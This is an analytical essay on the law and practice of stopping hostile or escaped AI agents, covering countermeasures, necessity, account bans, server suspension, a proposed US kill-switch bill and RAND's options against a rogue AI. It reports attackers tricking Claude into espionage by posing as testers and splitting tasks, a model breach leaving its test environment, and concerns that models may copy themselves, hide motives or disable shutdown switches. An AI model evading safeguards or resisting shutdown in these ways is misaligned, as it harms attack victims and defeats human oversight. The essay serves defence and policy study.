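Before taking countermeasures, an injured state is supposed to call on the other state to stop, announce what it intends to do and offer to negotiate. The Articles on State Responsibility let it skip the announcement and the offer in urgent cases, but their wording still requires the initial call. The UK government denies that a state must always give notice, particularly when doing so would reveal covert capabilities. According to Chatham House, many states had already questioned or opposed some of the conditions for countermeasures while the International Law Commission was drafting them, and the United States considered the conditions other than necessity and proportionality "far from clear".

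An AI agent could move to another country while A's diplomats are still working out whom to call. A's defending agent could instead send an automatic demand to a contact point in B, but the demand would be a formality if the defending agent struck two seconds later. Calling B and allowing time for an answer is often worthwhile, since B's police may be able to switch off the server without breaching international law.

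If an attack is short, the breach may be over before A can respond. The UK argues that a pattern of brief cyber activities can amount to one unlawful act. This argument fits agents that attack in bursts, but A would need evidence that the same state was behind all the attacks.

A countermeasure should also be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. The GCSP's *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2024), a paper by European and Chinese experts, lists this condition, so the condition has support beyond NATO's members. Pausing a server easily meets it. Erasing a server meets it only if A first makes a copy, and copying the ferry company's customer records would be a further intrusion. A has to end the countermeasure once B complies, but B may be unable to stop its agent if it has lost control of it. Pressure on B is then useful only for obtaining information, help or compensation.

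Only states may take countermeasures. A pharmacy that enters a foreign server can't justify it as a countermeasure, no matter how carefully it limits the damage. A government may hire a company to act for it, as the United States plans to do under its August memorandum, but the government must then meet the conditions for countermeasures and is responsible for what its contractor does.

A country whose hospitals are under attack may not have a capable defending agent and may want an ally to act instead. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, argues that states which are not themselves injured may help with the victim's countermeasures but may not take their own. By Delerue's count, only six states clearly support some form of countermeasure by uninjured states: Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland and Poland. Austria limits this to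 breaches of obligations owed to the whole international community, which it thinks cyber activities would rarely breach. An ally that lends the victim software is helping. If the ally also runs the defending agent on its own computers and chooses the target, it is hard to see how the countermeasure is still the victim's.

If Country A takes a countermeasure against Country B, that doesn't excuse a breach of A's obligations to other countries. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* gives the example of shutting down infrastructure important for communication across a larger region. Slowing a website in Country C would not necessarily violate C's rights, but disabling a machine there might. O'Meara cites a warning that investigators may trace a single attack to more than a hundred states. A would need a justification for each state where it wanted to disable something.

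### The duty of the country that hosts the attack

A state may also violate international law by letting others attack from its territory. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters, and said that states must not knowingly allow others to use their territory to violate another state's rights. Rules 6 and 7 of the Tallinn Manual apply this duty of due diligence to cyber operations.

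The duty could be very useful against AI agents. A may never find out who runs the agent, but it can tell B about the server. If B could cut off the server but doesn't, A may be entitled to take countermeasures against B for that failure. A no longer needs to establish who sent the agent, only whether B did what it reasonably could, which is much easier.

Several governments don't accept that the duty is binding in cyberspace. The CCDCOE's *Cyber countermeasures against an enabling State* lists Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada among those that have described it as a voluntary norm. The duty also requires only reasonable efforts, so a poor country with few investigators may not be breaking the law if it fails to stop an agent. An agent that spends ten minutes on each host could pass through a dozen countries before any of them had time to act.

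### The plea of necessity

Sometimes no state is at fault, for instance when an agent with no known operator attacks from a country that is doing its best to help. A may then have to rely on the plea of necessity, which is Rule 26 in the Tallinn Manual and Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility. The plea excuses a breach of international law that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it is separate from the necessity test for self-defence.

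The Commission's classic example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off England in 1967. Although Liberia had done nothing to Britain, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and nobody protested. The hijacked server in B is similar, except that it is inside another country and somebody is still using it.

The plea of necessity requires neither attribution nor an earlier wrong, so Spáčil's *Plea of Necessity* calls it a key to protection against operations that nobody can attribute. Arimatsu and Schmitt think it is often a more defensible basis than self-defence or countermeasures for responding to serious cyber operations. France and Germany have both accepted that it can apply. Another government, quoted in the CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, adds that the damage doesn't have to be physical.

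The conditions are strict, however:

- The response must be the only way to avert the danger. Other lawful means rule out the plea even if they cost more or are less convenient. If the hospitals can safely disconnect from the internet, A may not disable the server to spare them the trouble.
- It must not seriously impair an essential interest of B, of any other state to which A owes the obligation, or of the international community. Ferry tickets would rarely qualify as an essential interest, but a region's ambulance service would. Read literally, this bars A even if it expects to save more lives than it costs, although the Commission's commentary speaks of reasonably assessing the competing interests.
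- A must not have contributed to the danger. If the agent escaped from A's own military laboratory, A will have trouble relying on the plea. An unpatched hospital computer probably isn't enough, since the contribution has to be substantial.

The plea also leaves open whether A must compensate people for their losses. Compensation would be fair to the ferry company, which nobody has accused of wrongdoing.

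France says that it does not take such measures systematically but makes a political decision in each case. That policy would be hard to reconcile with a defending agent that relies on the plea of necessity whenever its estimate of the danger passes a threshold. The plea exists for rare emergencies, and relying on it every week would amount to claiming a general permission to enter foreign computers.

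### Whether stopping a server or deleting data is an attack

The armed-conflict rules on distinction and proportionality protect civilians mainly against "attacks", which the 1977 protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. States disagree about which cyber operations are violent enough. Liivoja arranges their views from narrow to broad in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026). Applied to what A's defending agent might do to the server, they give these results:

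| Effect on the server | Only physical harm counts | Needing new parts also counts | Loss of function also counts | Destroying data may also count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It overheats and burns out | Attack | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| It won't start until someone replaces a part | Disputed | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| It won't work until someone reinstalls the software | No attack | No attack | Attack | Attack |
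| It works, but the ferry company's records are gone | No attack | No attack | No attack | Possibly an attack |

All the Tallinn experts agreed that physical harm counts, and most thought that a need for new parts was a form of physical damage. Only a minority accepted the third view. Ukraine recently adopted a combination of the first two views. Several other states now accept that data can be an object in its own right.

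On the narrow views, an army could delete a civilian company's records without assessing whether the harm was excessive. It would still owe civilians the much vaguer duty of "constant care" under Rule 114. The narrow views are easier to defend as readings of a 1977 text than as protection for civilians today. Kolb and Germanier know of only two cyberattacks that might have caused physical harm outside their target, whereas the CyberPeace Institute has counted 510 disruptive attacks on Ukraine and 187 on Russia during their war.

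In the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), Klonowska summarises a November 2025 workshop where experts discussed a compromise. Some would protect only essential data, which Klonowska considers impractical, partly because it is hard to say when data stop being essential. Others separate "content data", such as records and training data, from "process data", in which they include AI models. That would at least distinguish the ferry company's bookings from the hostile agent beside them, but it would put the company's own AI assistant in the same category as the hostile agent.

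### Distinction on shared machines

Distinction requires an army to attack only military objectives. These are objects that make an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. Nearly everything an AI agent runs on is civilian to begin with, so whether it is a military objective depends on how the enemy uses or intends to use it.

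Data centres have recently become targets in war. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and Iranian state television said the purpose was to identify the centres' role in supporting the enemy. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that this reverses what the law requires, because an attacker must establish a target's military role before attacking it. In case of doubt, the prevailing view is to treat the object as civilian. The same reasoning would prohibit a defending agent from disabling a server to see whether the attacks stop. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the reasons Russia and Ukraine have given for attacking each other's data centres.

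Once the enemy uses part of a building for military purposes, most lawyers regard the whole building as a military objective. They disagree about whether its civilian part counts in the proportionality assessment. The United States and Israel leave it out, at least when an attacker can't hit one part without damaging the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would count it. Kolb and Germanier support the ICRC's view, because in cyberspace the main harm is usually the loss of the target's own civilian function. If the server in B both attacked hospitals and dispatched ambulances, ignoring the second function would leave out nearly all the relevant harm. According to a Just Security article, both views require an attacker to count indirect deaths and injuries, but Kolb and Germanier read the American view as ignoring harm from the loss of the civilian use.

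Some methods of attack are unlawful against any target because the attacker cannot direct them or limit their effects. Kolb and Germanier include self-replicating viruses that may randomly reach civilian systems among these methods. O'Meara reaches a similar conclusion under the law of self-defence, which requires force to be directed at the source of the attack. Both objections would apply to a defending agent that copies itself from host to host in pursuit of an intruder, even if its payload were as narrowly targeted as Stuxnet's.

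The Manual's Rule 106 also restricts cyber booby traps. It probably doesn't cover text planted to mislead a hostile agent, because in the law of war a booby trap is a device designed to kill or injure. It might cover a planted command that made a medical device fail.

### Precautions when an agent chooses the target

Rules 114 to 120 of the Manual require an attacker to verify the target, choose the method that does the least harm to civilians, call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful and, where possible, give a warning. The law requires only feasible precautions, and fewer are feasible when an operation moves fast. Participants in the 2025 workshop thought that in a fast operation it may sometimes be reasonable to rely on an AI system's output without checking it. They also worried that people would skip the check out of habit even when they had time for it.

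Lack of time is a weaker excuse for a state that chose to field a fast agent and had months to prepare. It could have tested the agent, excluded certain targets and made sure the agent stops if it finds ambulance traffic on a server. The 1977 protocol requires its member states to review new weapons, but *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* reports that none has publicly disclosed such a review of an AI-driven cyber tool. States rarely publish their reviews, so some may be taking place in secret.

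A state that releases an agent that writes its own code should not be able to use the agent's unpredictability as a defence, because it knows that the agent may do something unexpected. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes factual causation, which requires that the harm would not have happened otherwise, from legal causation, which also requires that the harm was sufficiently direct and foreseeable. A state might therefore argue that it could not have foreseen what its agent would do, since particular effects are harder to foresee when an agent writes its own code.

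Most recent work finds that autonomy makes old problems worse without creating a need for new law. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* concludes that the core issues are not new, but that autonomous systems increase the risk of violations. Klonowska's summary of the workshop is similar, though some participants thought the technology was changing too fast for anyone to be confident. The question is becoming more urgent because, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, the US promised in its March 2026 cyber strategy to adopt AI agents for network defence and disruption.

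The ICRC is developing a digital emblem, an electronic equivalent of the red cross, to mark the computer systems of protected medical services. Liivoja reports that a version was tested in a 2025 military exercise and that preparations for real use began in the summer of 2026. Attackers must be able to check for the emblem without being noticed, because otherwise few armies would check. The emblem would suit defending agents particularly well, since an agent could check for it in a fraction of a second before acting against a server. However, it would cover only medical services that already have special protection in war, which would exclude many private clinics and the ferry company.

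## Cutting off an agent's accounts, computers or network

The companies that supply a hostile agent's model, computer, electricity and network connection can usually withdraw them lawfully and without breaking into any system, but doing so may also cut off people uninvolved in the attack. Banning one account might affect only the attacker, while blocking a network route can disconnect thousands of other customers.

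### Banning accounts: the espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that someone was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it.

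The attackers told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic eventually detected the attack from the sustained activity. A provider is well placed to notice such a pattern because it can see the requests concerning every target, while each target sees only the attack on itself.

Anthropic investigated for ten days. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Waiting to ban the accounts until it had found them all would have given the attackers less warning but more time to steal. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, the agent took two to six hours. With an account left open for all ten days, an agent could have carried out at least 40 such thefts in a row, so banning early seems right.

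The bans were precise, and Anthropic reports no harm to other customers. But the bans didn't undo the intrusions. The database example includes creating a hidden user account on the victim's system, and Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams. Those teams could continue without Claude until the victims found and closed the hidden ways in, so for those victims the notice was at least as important as the ban.

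Providers also ban accounts by mistake. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans for all kinds of violations in the first half of 2025, and 35,000 appeals. In the second half, it reported 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, or about one reversal for every 31 appeals. The reversal rate doesn't measure how many bans were wrong, because many people never appeal and Anthropic may reject some appeals that it should accept. In a separate study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity, but it chose the ones with enough detail to analyse the attackers' techniques. None of these figures measures how often providers ban legitimate security testers, who are easy to mistake for attackers because attackers pretend to be testers. A provider can restore an account in moments, but until it does, a company whose products depend on the model is out of service.

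### Revoking credentials

The account an attacking agent uses sometimes belongs to a victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals with suspected links to the ShinyHunters extortion group who stole API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach an AI model. They used one company's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Banning the company's account would have stopped them but also cut off the company. Revoking a stolen key stops the thief and lets the owner create a new one.

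Whoever issued a credential can revoke it, usually in seconds. The harm to others depends on who else uses the credential. If the pharmacy's accounting software also uses the accountant's login, cancelling the login stops the software until someone gives it a new one. That interruption is normally worth accepting, because an attacker can do a lot of damage quickly with a stolen credential. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

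Revoking an agent's credentials works equally well wherever the attacker runs the model. But the agent may hold other credentials or have created a new account for itself, so the defender has to look for those too.

### Suspending a cloud machine

If the pharmacy reports the clinic's server, the cloud company can probably suspend it under its contract, and a court can sometimes order it to. Who else the suspension affects depends on where the agent is running. If the attacker has rented a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares hardware with others), suspending it affects nobody else. If the agent is running on the clinic's machine, suspending that machine also takes down the appointment book, and suspending the clinic's whole account may take down its website and email as well.

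The cloud company can often do less harm by blocking only the server's connection to the pharmacy and any other suspicious traffic, which leaves the appointment book online. If it has to stop the server, it should pause the server and save a copy to preserve the clinic's data and the evidence. A paused server is easy to restart, but unless someone removes the agent first, it will restart too.

If a company suspended servers whenever anyone complained, an attacker could take the clinic offline just by sending a forged report. The company should therefore check its own records before acting. This needn't take long, because the company can see whether the server is receiving large amounts of data from the pharmacy.

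Suspension achieves less against an attacker who expects it. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that kept its malware on disposable servers. Whenever a security product detected one of the operation's tools, AI agents rewrote the tool until the product no longer detected it.

### Cutting power or blocking network routes

The owner of a data centre can switch off a group of machines or the whole building, and a utility can disconnect the site, perhaps on a government's orders. Cutting the power stops everything running on the affected machines, including hospital records systems and other companies' websites. A sudden loss of power can also corrupt data, so switching the machines back on doesn't undo all the harm. Many data centres have batteries and generators that keep them running when the grid fails, so the authorities would usually need the owner's help. But an owner who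 cooperates can normally disconnect just the machines the agent is using. Cutting power to a whole cluster therefore passes the necessity test mainly when the owner can't tell which machines those are, has lost control of them or refuses to cooperate.

Blocking a network route can affect even more systems. An internet company can drop traffic to a single IP address on its own network, but to make a server unreachable worldwide, networks have to stop carrying the route to it. Most networks don't accept routes for blocks of fewer than 256 addresses, so the other servers in the block go offline too, and a single address may serve many websites. Restoring the route is quick, but the people running those other servers may not know why they lost service or whom to ask.

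| Step | Who can take or order it | Who else loses service | How to undo it | Effect on a model the attacker runs privately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban an account | The provider | Usually nobody, unless the account is stolen | Restore the account | None |
| Revoke a credential | Whoever issued it | Anyone who shares the credential | Issue a new one | Ends that access |
| Suspend a cloud machine | The cloud company or a court | Whoever rents the machine, and their customers | Remove the agent and restart | May remove a rented relay, but not the model |
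| Cut power to a cluster | The data centre's owner, a utility or a government | Every customer in the cluster | Restore power and repair lost data | None, unless the authorities can find the building |
| Block a network route | Internet companies, courts or regulators | Everyone at the blocked addresses | Remove the block | Cuts the agent off until it finds another route |

An attacker who downloads a model and runs it on a private computer avoids only some of these measures. No provider can ban the account, and no cloud company can suspend the machine. But the agent still has to reach its victims over the internet, usually through rented or hijacked servers that hide the attacker's address, and defenders can cut those servers off one by one. This slows the agent but shifts the damage towards bystanders, because defenders can't reach the model itself and the servers they can cut off may belong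 to uninvolved people, such as a dentist whose office server was hijacked.

### Agent identifiers and customer checks

Many of these steps would be more precise if defenders knew whose agent they were dealing with. An agent identifier is a label that an agent sends with its requests. It might name the agent, the company that runs it and a contact for complaints, with a digital signature to make forgery difficult. If the travel agency's hijacked booking agent carried one, the pharmacy could contact the agency during the attack. The provider could then suspend that one agent and leave the agency's other agents running.

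Identifiers are less useful for catching criminals. A hostile agent can leave its identifier out, and a missing identifier proves little while many honest agents also lack one. An attacker who steals a company's signing key can send a valid identifier and make the company look responsible. A defender therefore has good reason to telephone whoever an identifier names, but only weak grounds for attacking their computers. Identifiers could also let websites track the people agents work for. A code that only the provider can connect to a customer could limit this tracking.

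Customer checks work earlier, by establishing who is opening an account. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026) preserves a support page on which Anthropic says it has begun asking for proof of identity in a few situations, such as access to certain capabilities. Cloud companies could make similar checks before renting out large amounts of computing power. Verifying names makes it harder for a banned customer to return under a new account. In the espionage case, checking whether the customers really worked for security companies might have exposed them sooner. But a state can give its hackers convincing documents, and a thief with a stolen API key benefits from checks that the real owner has passed.

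### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the US government order some of these measures. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models were involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argues that no current law guarantees that the companies behind the most powerful models can shut those models down.

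The bill covers companies that offer other people access to an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would have to be able to suspend individual accounts, end all access and shut the system down. They would also have to report any of these incidents within 15 days:

- Interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
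- Unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage.
- The system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

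This proportionality test compares the order with the incident and doesn't mention harm to customers. The department must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its general rules on shutdown capabilities, but the clause on emergency orders doesn't repeat that duty or require the least harmful order that would work. An incident can also count as a loss of control however little harm it causes, so a minor deviation could justify an order. An explicit necessity test would fix much of this. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the bill raises concerns about continuity of service, which matters to business customers.

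The bill makes orders easier to reverse. A company must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and tell users about the order as far as it can. It has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. The department then has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The order stays in force meanwhile, so a mistaken shutdown could easily last a week. The company can also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill gives its customers no right to appeal.

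People could realistically lose access to a widely used model for a week. In June 2026 the US government, citing security concerns, used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic restored global access to Fable two weeks later. No agent had escaped, but the case shows that an order covering a whole model can affect many more people than one covering particular accounts.

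The bill might not have covered the intrusion that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The part of the exclusion that covers red-teaming might not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents arguably left theirs when they reached the internet. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

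An order also could not recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Semafor adds that a capable model may resist by copying itself elsewhere, hiding its motives or disabling the switch. The bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress begins in January.

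### An agent spread across the world

Every measure described so far depends on someone who controls part of what the agent needs. In the most extreme scenario, copies of an uncontrolled agent are running in many countries, and nobody can find them all. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three responses that the United States might in theory carry out alone and at short notice. Vermeer told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

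The most destructive option is an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground, which induces high voltages in wires and circuits. At its strongest, the pulse could put 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long, enough to ruin small components. But buildings weaken it considerably. Metal siding without windows can reduce the field to a tenth, and large computing facilities may have good shielding of this kind. Power lines are long and exposed, so the pulse might wreck the electricity grid, on which everyone depends, and leave many of the agent's computers intact.

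One detonation would produce a near-maximum field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. There would also have to be pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Vermeer lists four assumptions that would all have to hold:

- The pulse would do enough damage to the electronics that the agent uses. Nobody can establish this without setting off a real one.
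- The United States has enough suitable weapons and can deliver them to the right places.
- The damage would hurt the agent more than it hurt people's ability to survive and fight back.
- Other nuclear powers would not mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four would hold. If officials knew where the agent was running, they could cut the power to just those data centres or that region, which would do much less damage.

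### Shutting down the internet

A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the agent from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three methods:

- Withdrawing routes. The largest network companies would stop announcing how to reach the addresses they control. The US government would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
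- Disabling the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate its root servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States, so this is the most feasible method. Stored copies of the records would keep many names working for about a day.
- Disconnecting the physical links. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

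Changing internet routes or website names would stop ordinary users more reliably than a capable agent. People need website names because they can't remember numerical addresses, but an agent can store those addresses. The agent might also find its own routes through smaller networks.

Shutting down the internet would cause enormous collateral damage because payments, public safety, traffic control and many industrial systems depend on it, and the harm would grow every day. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the agent. People would still have to find and remove every copy, without the internet to help them organise the work.

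### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

Vermeer's remaining option is to send other programs after the agent. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the agent. A "hunter/killer" AI would also spread, but remove the agent from each machine it reached. Vermeer considers these more targeted than a pulse or a shutdown, but speculative, and warns that people could lose control of them too.

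To work, vermin would have to get into the same computers as the agent and take resources from it, even though the agent might be more capable. They would also slow down or crash other programs on those computers. A hunter/killer would need to recognise every version of an agent that can rewrite itself, and remove it without damaging the owner's files. The worm Welchia had a much easier task in 2003 and still clogged the networks it was meant to protect.

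Vermeer intends the vermin to be narrow tools with little or no ability to act as agents, but they are also supposed to modify themselves to colonise new kinds of computer. These requirements conflict, because a program adaptable enough to follow a capable agent everywhere would be hard to keep narrow. It would also be hard to remove afterwards, and the defenders might then face two uncontrolled programs.

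### How large and how certain the threat would have to be

Vermeer assumes officials have already established that the agent poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat. In a real crisis, establishing this might be the hardest part, and officials might have less than the week that Smith and colleagues' exercise allowed for identifying the attacker.

A rough calculation shows how much certainty matters. Suppose officials count each death that a response causes as heavily as two deaths that it prevents. Suppose also that, if the threat is real, each response lowers the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. A response is then proportionate only if the number of people the disaster would kill is more than

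2 × deaths caused by the response ÷ (certainty that the threat is real × 0.1).

The death tolls for the responses below are invented.

| Response | Deaths it causes | Deaths threatened, if officials are 90% certain | Deaths threatened, if officials are 10% certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power to one cluster | 10 | More than about 220 | More than 2,000 |
| Shutting down the internet | 100,000 | More than about 2.2 million | More than 20 million |
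| Electromagnetic pulses over several regions | 20 million | More than about 440 million | More than 4 billion |

On these figures, a threat to a few hundred people could justify a power cut, but only a threat several times deadlier than the Second World War could justify the pulses, even if officials were nearly certain of the threat. If they were only 10% certain, the agent would have to threaten about half of humanity. A mistaken pulse would be one of the worst disasters in history, and nobody could reverse it.

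The necessity test is stricter still, because it compares each response with the next mildest one. Suppose pulses would lower the chance of disaster by 12 percentage points and an internet shutdown would lower it by 10. The extra two points would have to justify the 19.9 million additional deaths from using pulses instead of a shutdown, which at 90% certainty would require a threat to about 2.2 billion people. If the pulses damaged the defenders more than the agent, they would raise the chance of disaster, and no threat would be large enough to justify them.

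The calculation leaves out the risk of nuclear retaliation, which makes the pulses look better than they are. It also treats the world as one country. Most of the people who would die in a global blackout live under governments that would have no say in the decision, and international law's plea of necessity does not allow a state to seriously impair other states' essential interests. Governments could agree on some thresholds in advance, but that would not make the measures more likely to work.

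### Delay, defend, detect and disrupt

Vermeer concludes that preventing the situation matters most, because none of the existing tools is reliable. A plan published in 2026 for dealing with highly autonomous cyber-capable agents also puts much of the work before an attack. These are agents that could run complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without human direction. The plan has four layers:

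- Delay the spread of the most dangerous capabilities. Developers protect their models' weights from theft and give the strongest hacking abilities to vetted defenders first. A limit on how much data can leave a data centre helps because the weights are so large. If a model takes up 2,000 gigabytes and the limit is 20 gigabytes a day, stealing it takes 100 days.
- Defend likely targets. AI tools find and repair software flaws before an agent can use them, and governments help organisations such as hospitals and small utilities that can't afford this.
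- Detect hostile agents. Companies set up honeypots, learn to recognise the agents' habits and share what they find.
- Disrupt the agents that get through. Providers and cloud companies cut off computing power, banks cut off money, and network companies block traffic. Defenders may also try to confuse the agent's model, for example with planted instructions.

Most of these measures are untested against such capable agents, and the plan doesn't rely on any one of them. They also reinforce one another. Detection identifies which accounts to suspend, and delay gives hospitals time to repair their systems. Delaying and defending can be expensive, and vetting may turn away honest researchers, but none of the three requires anyone to damage a bystander's computer.

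The plan also allows for an outcome between eradicating an escaped agent and losing to it. Constant pressure from providers and the police might keep the number of copies low, much as it limits ordinary cybercrime today. If so, an internet shutdown would be unnecessary even though some copies survived. The pressure might fail if the agent found a cheap way to improve itself. It might also fail if a government or militia gave the agent a safe place to run in return for money, because a request to that host would achieve nothing.

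*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) recommends non-digital backups for critical infrastructure. These would limit the damage from both an escaped agent and the effort to stop it. A hospital that can work on paper for two days is much less vulnerable to an attack, or to a cloud company having to switch off the hospital's server to stop an agent.

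## Human approval, speed and keeping a defending agent within its limits

Somebody has to decide when to cancel a login or cut off a server, and people decide slowly. The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to get from the first computer it enters to another one or to a more powerful account. The average in 2025 was 29 minutes, and the fastest was 27 seconds. A technician who needs fifteen minutes to wake up, log in and understand an alert might be in time to stop the average intruder but would be too late for the fastest.

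### The argument from speed

Many conclude that defending systems must act without waiting for people. An official at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, makes this argument in GovCIO Media & Research's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems*. The official says that if attackers use AI agents, defenders will have to use the same tools and respond at the same speed, so it is critical to work out what limits the tools should have. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA also wants organisations to authorise containment in advance.

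Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm and writes as MalwareTech, replied in September 2026 that fast automated attacks are not new. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm's infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, and it reached almost every vulnerable computer within ten minutes. Breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT appeared. AI models are also slow compared with ordinary programs. Hutchins estimates that a leading model would take 20 seconds to four and a half minutes to process attack data the length of his article.

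He thinks most of the delay is in the organisation under attack. Software may raise an alarm within seconds, but then an analyst checks it, someone declares an incident, and other departments discuss whether they can tolerate a shutdown. If the final repairs take 30 minutes, even an AI analyst that answers instantly won't stop an intruder who needs only 29.

Hutchins's remedy is automatic but doesn't need AI. Some alarms, such as the one for a program that copies passwords out of a computer's memory, are rarely false. He would have these alarms isolate the computer and lock the affected accounts at once, which ordinary security software can already do. He argues that "you can't un-ransom a network", whereas people can reconnect a computer later.

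Hutchins called AI-automated attacks extremely rare, but by the end of November CISA was reporting numerous incidents. His main point still holds, because the attacking agents use familiar techniques. However, Zurier (2026) explains in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* that these agents also let attackers try a greater variety of paths, which makes it harder to write a fixed rule for each one. The argument from speed therefore shows that some responses must run without a person's approval, but not that an AI model has to choose them.

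### When acting first is worth the risk

A simple calculation helps to decide which responses can run without approval. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is correct. Let *B* be the loss that the defender prevents by acting immediately instead of waiting for a person, and *C* the harm done if the alarm is false. Acting first is better on average if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means that *p* must be greater than *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*). These are invented figures for the pharmacy:

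| Automatic response | Benefit of not waiting (*B*) | Harm if mistaken (*C*) | Alarm must be correct at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one office computer | $50,000 | $200 | 0.4% of the time |
| Isolate the computer that prints medicine labels | $50,000 | $5,000 | 9% of the time |
| Wipe an unknown server, after cancelling the stolen login | $5,000 | $300,000 | 98% of the time |

The benefit in the last row is small because cancelling the login has already stopped the copying. The calculation also makes wiping the server look better than it is, because wiping it can harm an innocent owner even when the alarm about an attack is correct.

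Isolating a computer causes little disruption only if it happens occasionally. An intruder who learns the rule could set off false alarms on all 300 of the pharmacy's computers and close the business without damaging anything. The pharmacy could let the system isolate five computers an hour and require it to call a technician before isolating more. An intruder could deliberately use up this allowance, so a technician has to be available to answer the call.

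### MonsterMind and automatic return fire

The US government reportedly worked on a much riskier kind of automatic response long before today's AI agents. In 2014 Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), described MonsterMind, a programme the NSA was still developing. It would search internet traffic for signs of a foreign cyberattack and stop the attack without human involvement. Zetter (2014) reported that it could also strike back, although few details were available. The public account rests on Snowden's word.

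Snowden objected that the system would hit the wrong machines. The Moscow Times (2014) explains that attackers often route their traffic through third countries, so the system could misidentify the source. In Snowden's example, someone in China makes an attack look Russian, and the United States retaliates against a Russian hospital.

This is a strong objection to the retaliatory strikes but a weak one to the blocking. If MonsterMind blocked the hospital's traffic by mistake, the hospital might be unable to reach some American websites for an hour. (Blocking has a different problem, which is that the NSA would have to inspect a vast amount of private traffic to spot the attacks.)

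### What to authorise in advance

In September 2026, Baldoni, the first head of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, drew a distinction that allows a compromise. Governments would pre-authorise narrow, reversible steps on a company's own systems and keep control of any other action. Defending agents could then block connections, revoke credentials, isolate systems or redirect traffic almost instantly.

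Baldoni takes Microsoft's help to Ukraine in 2022 as a model. Hours before the Russian invasion, Microsoft detected destructive malware in Ukrainian networks, warned the government and distributed new protections through its own security product. Microsoft acted quickly, without anyone having to enter a Russian computer.

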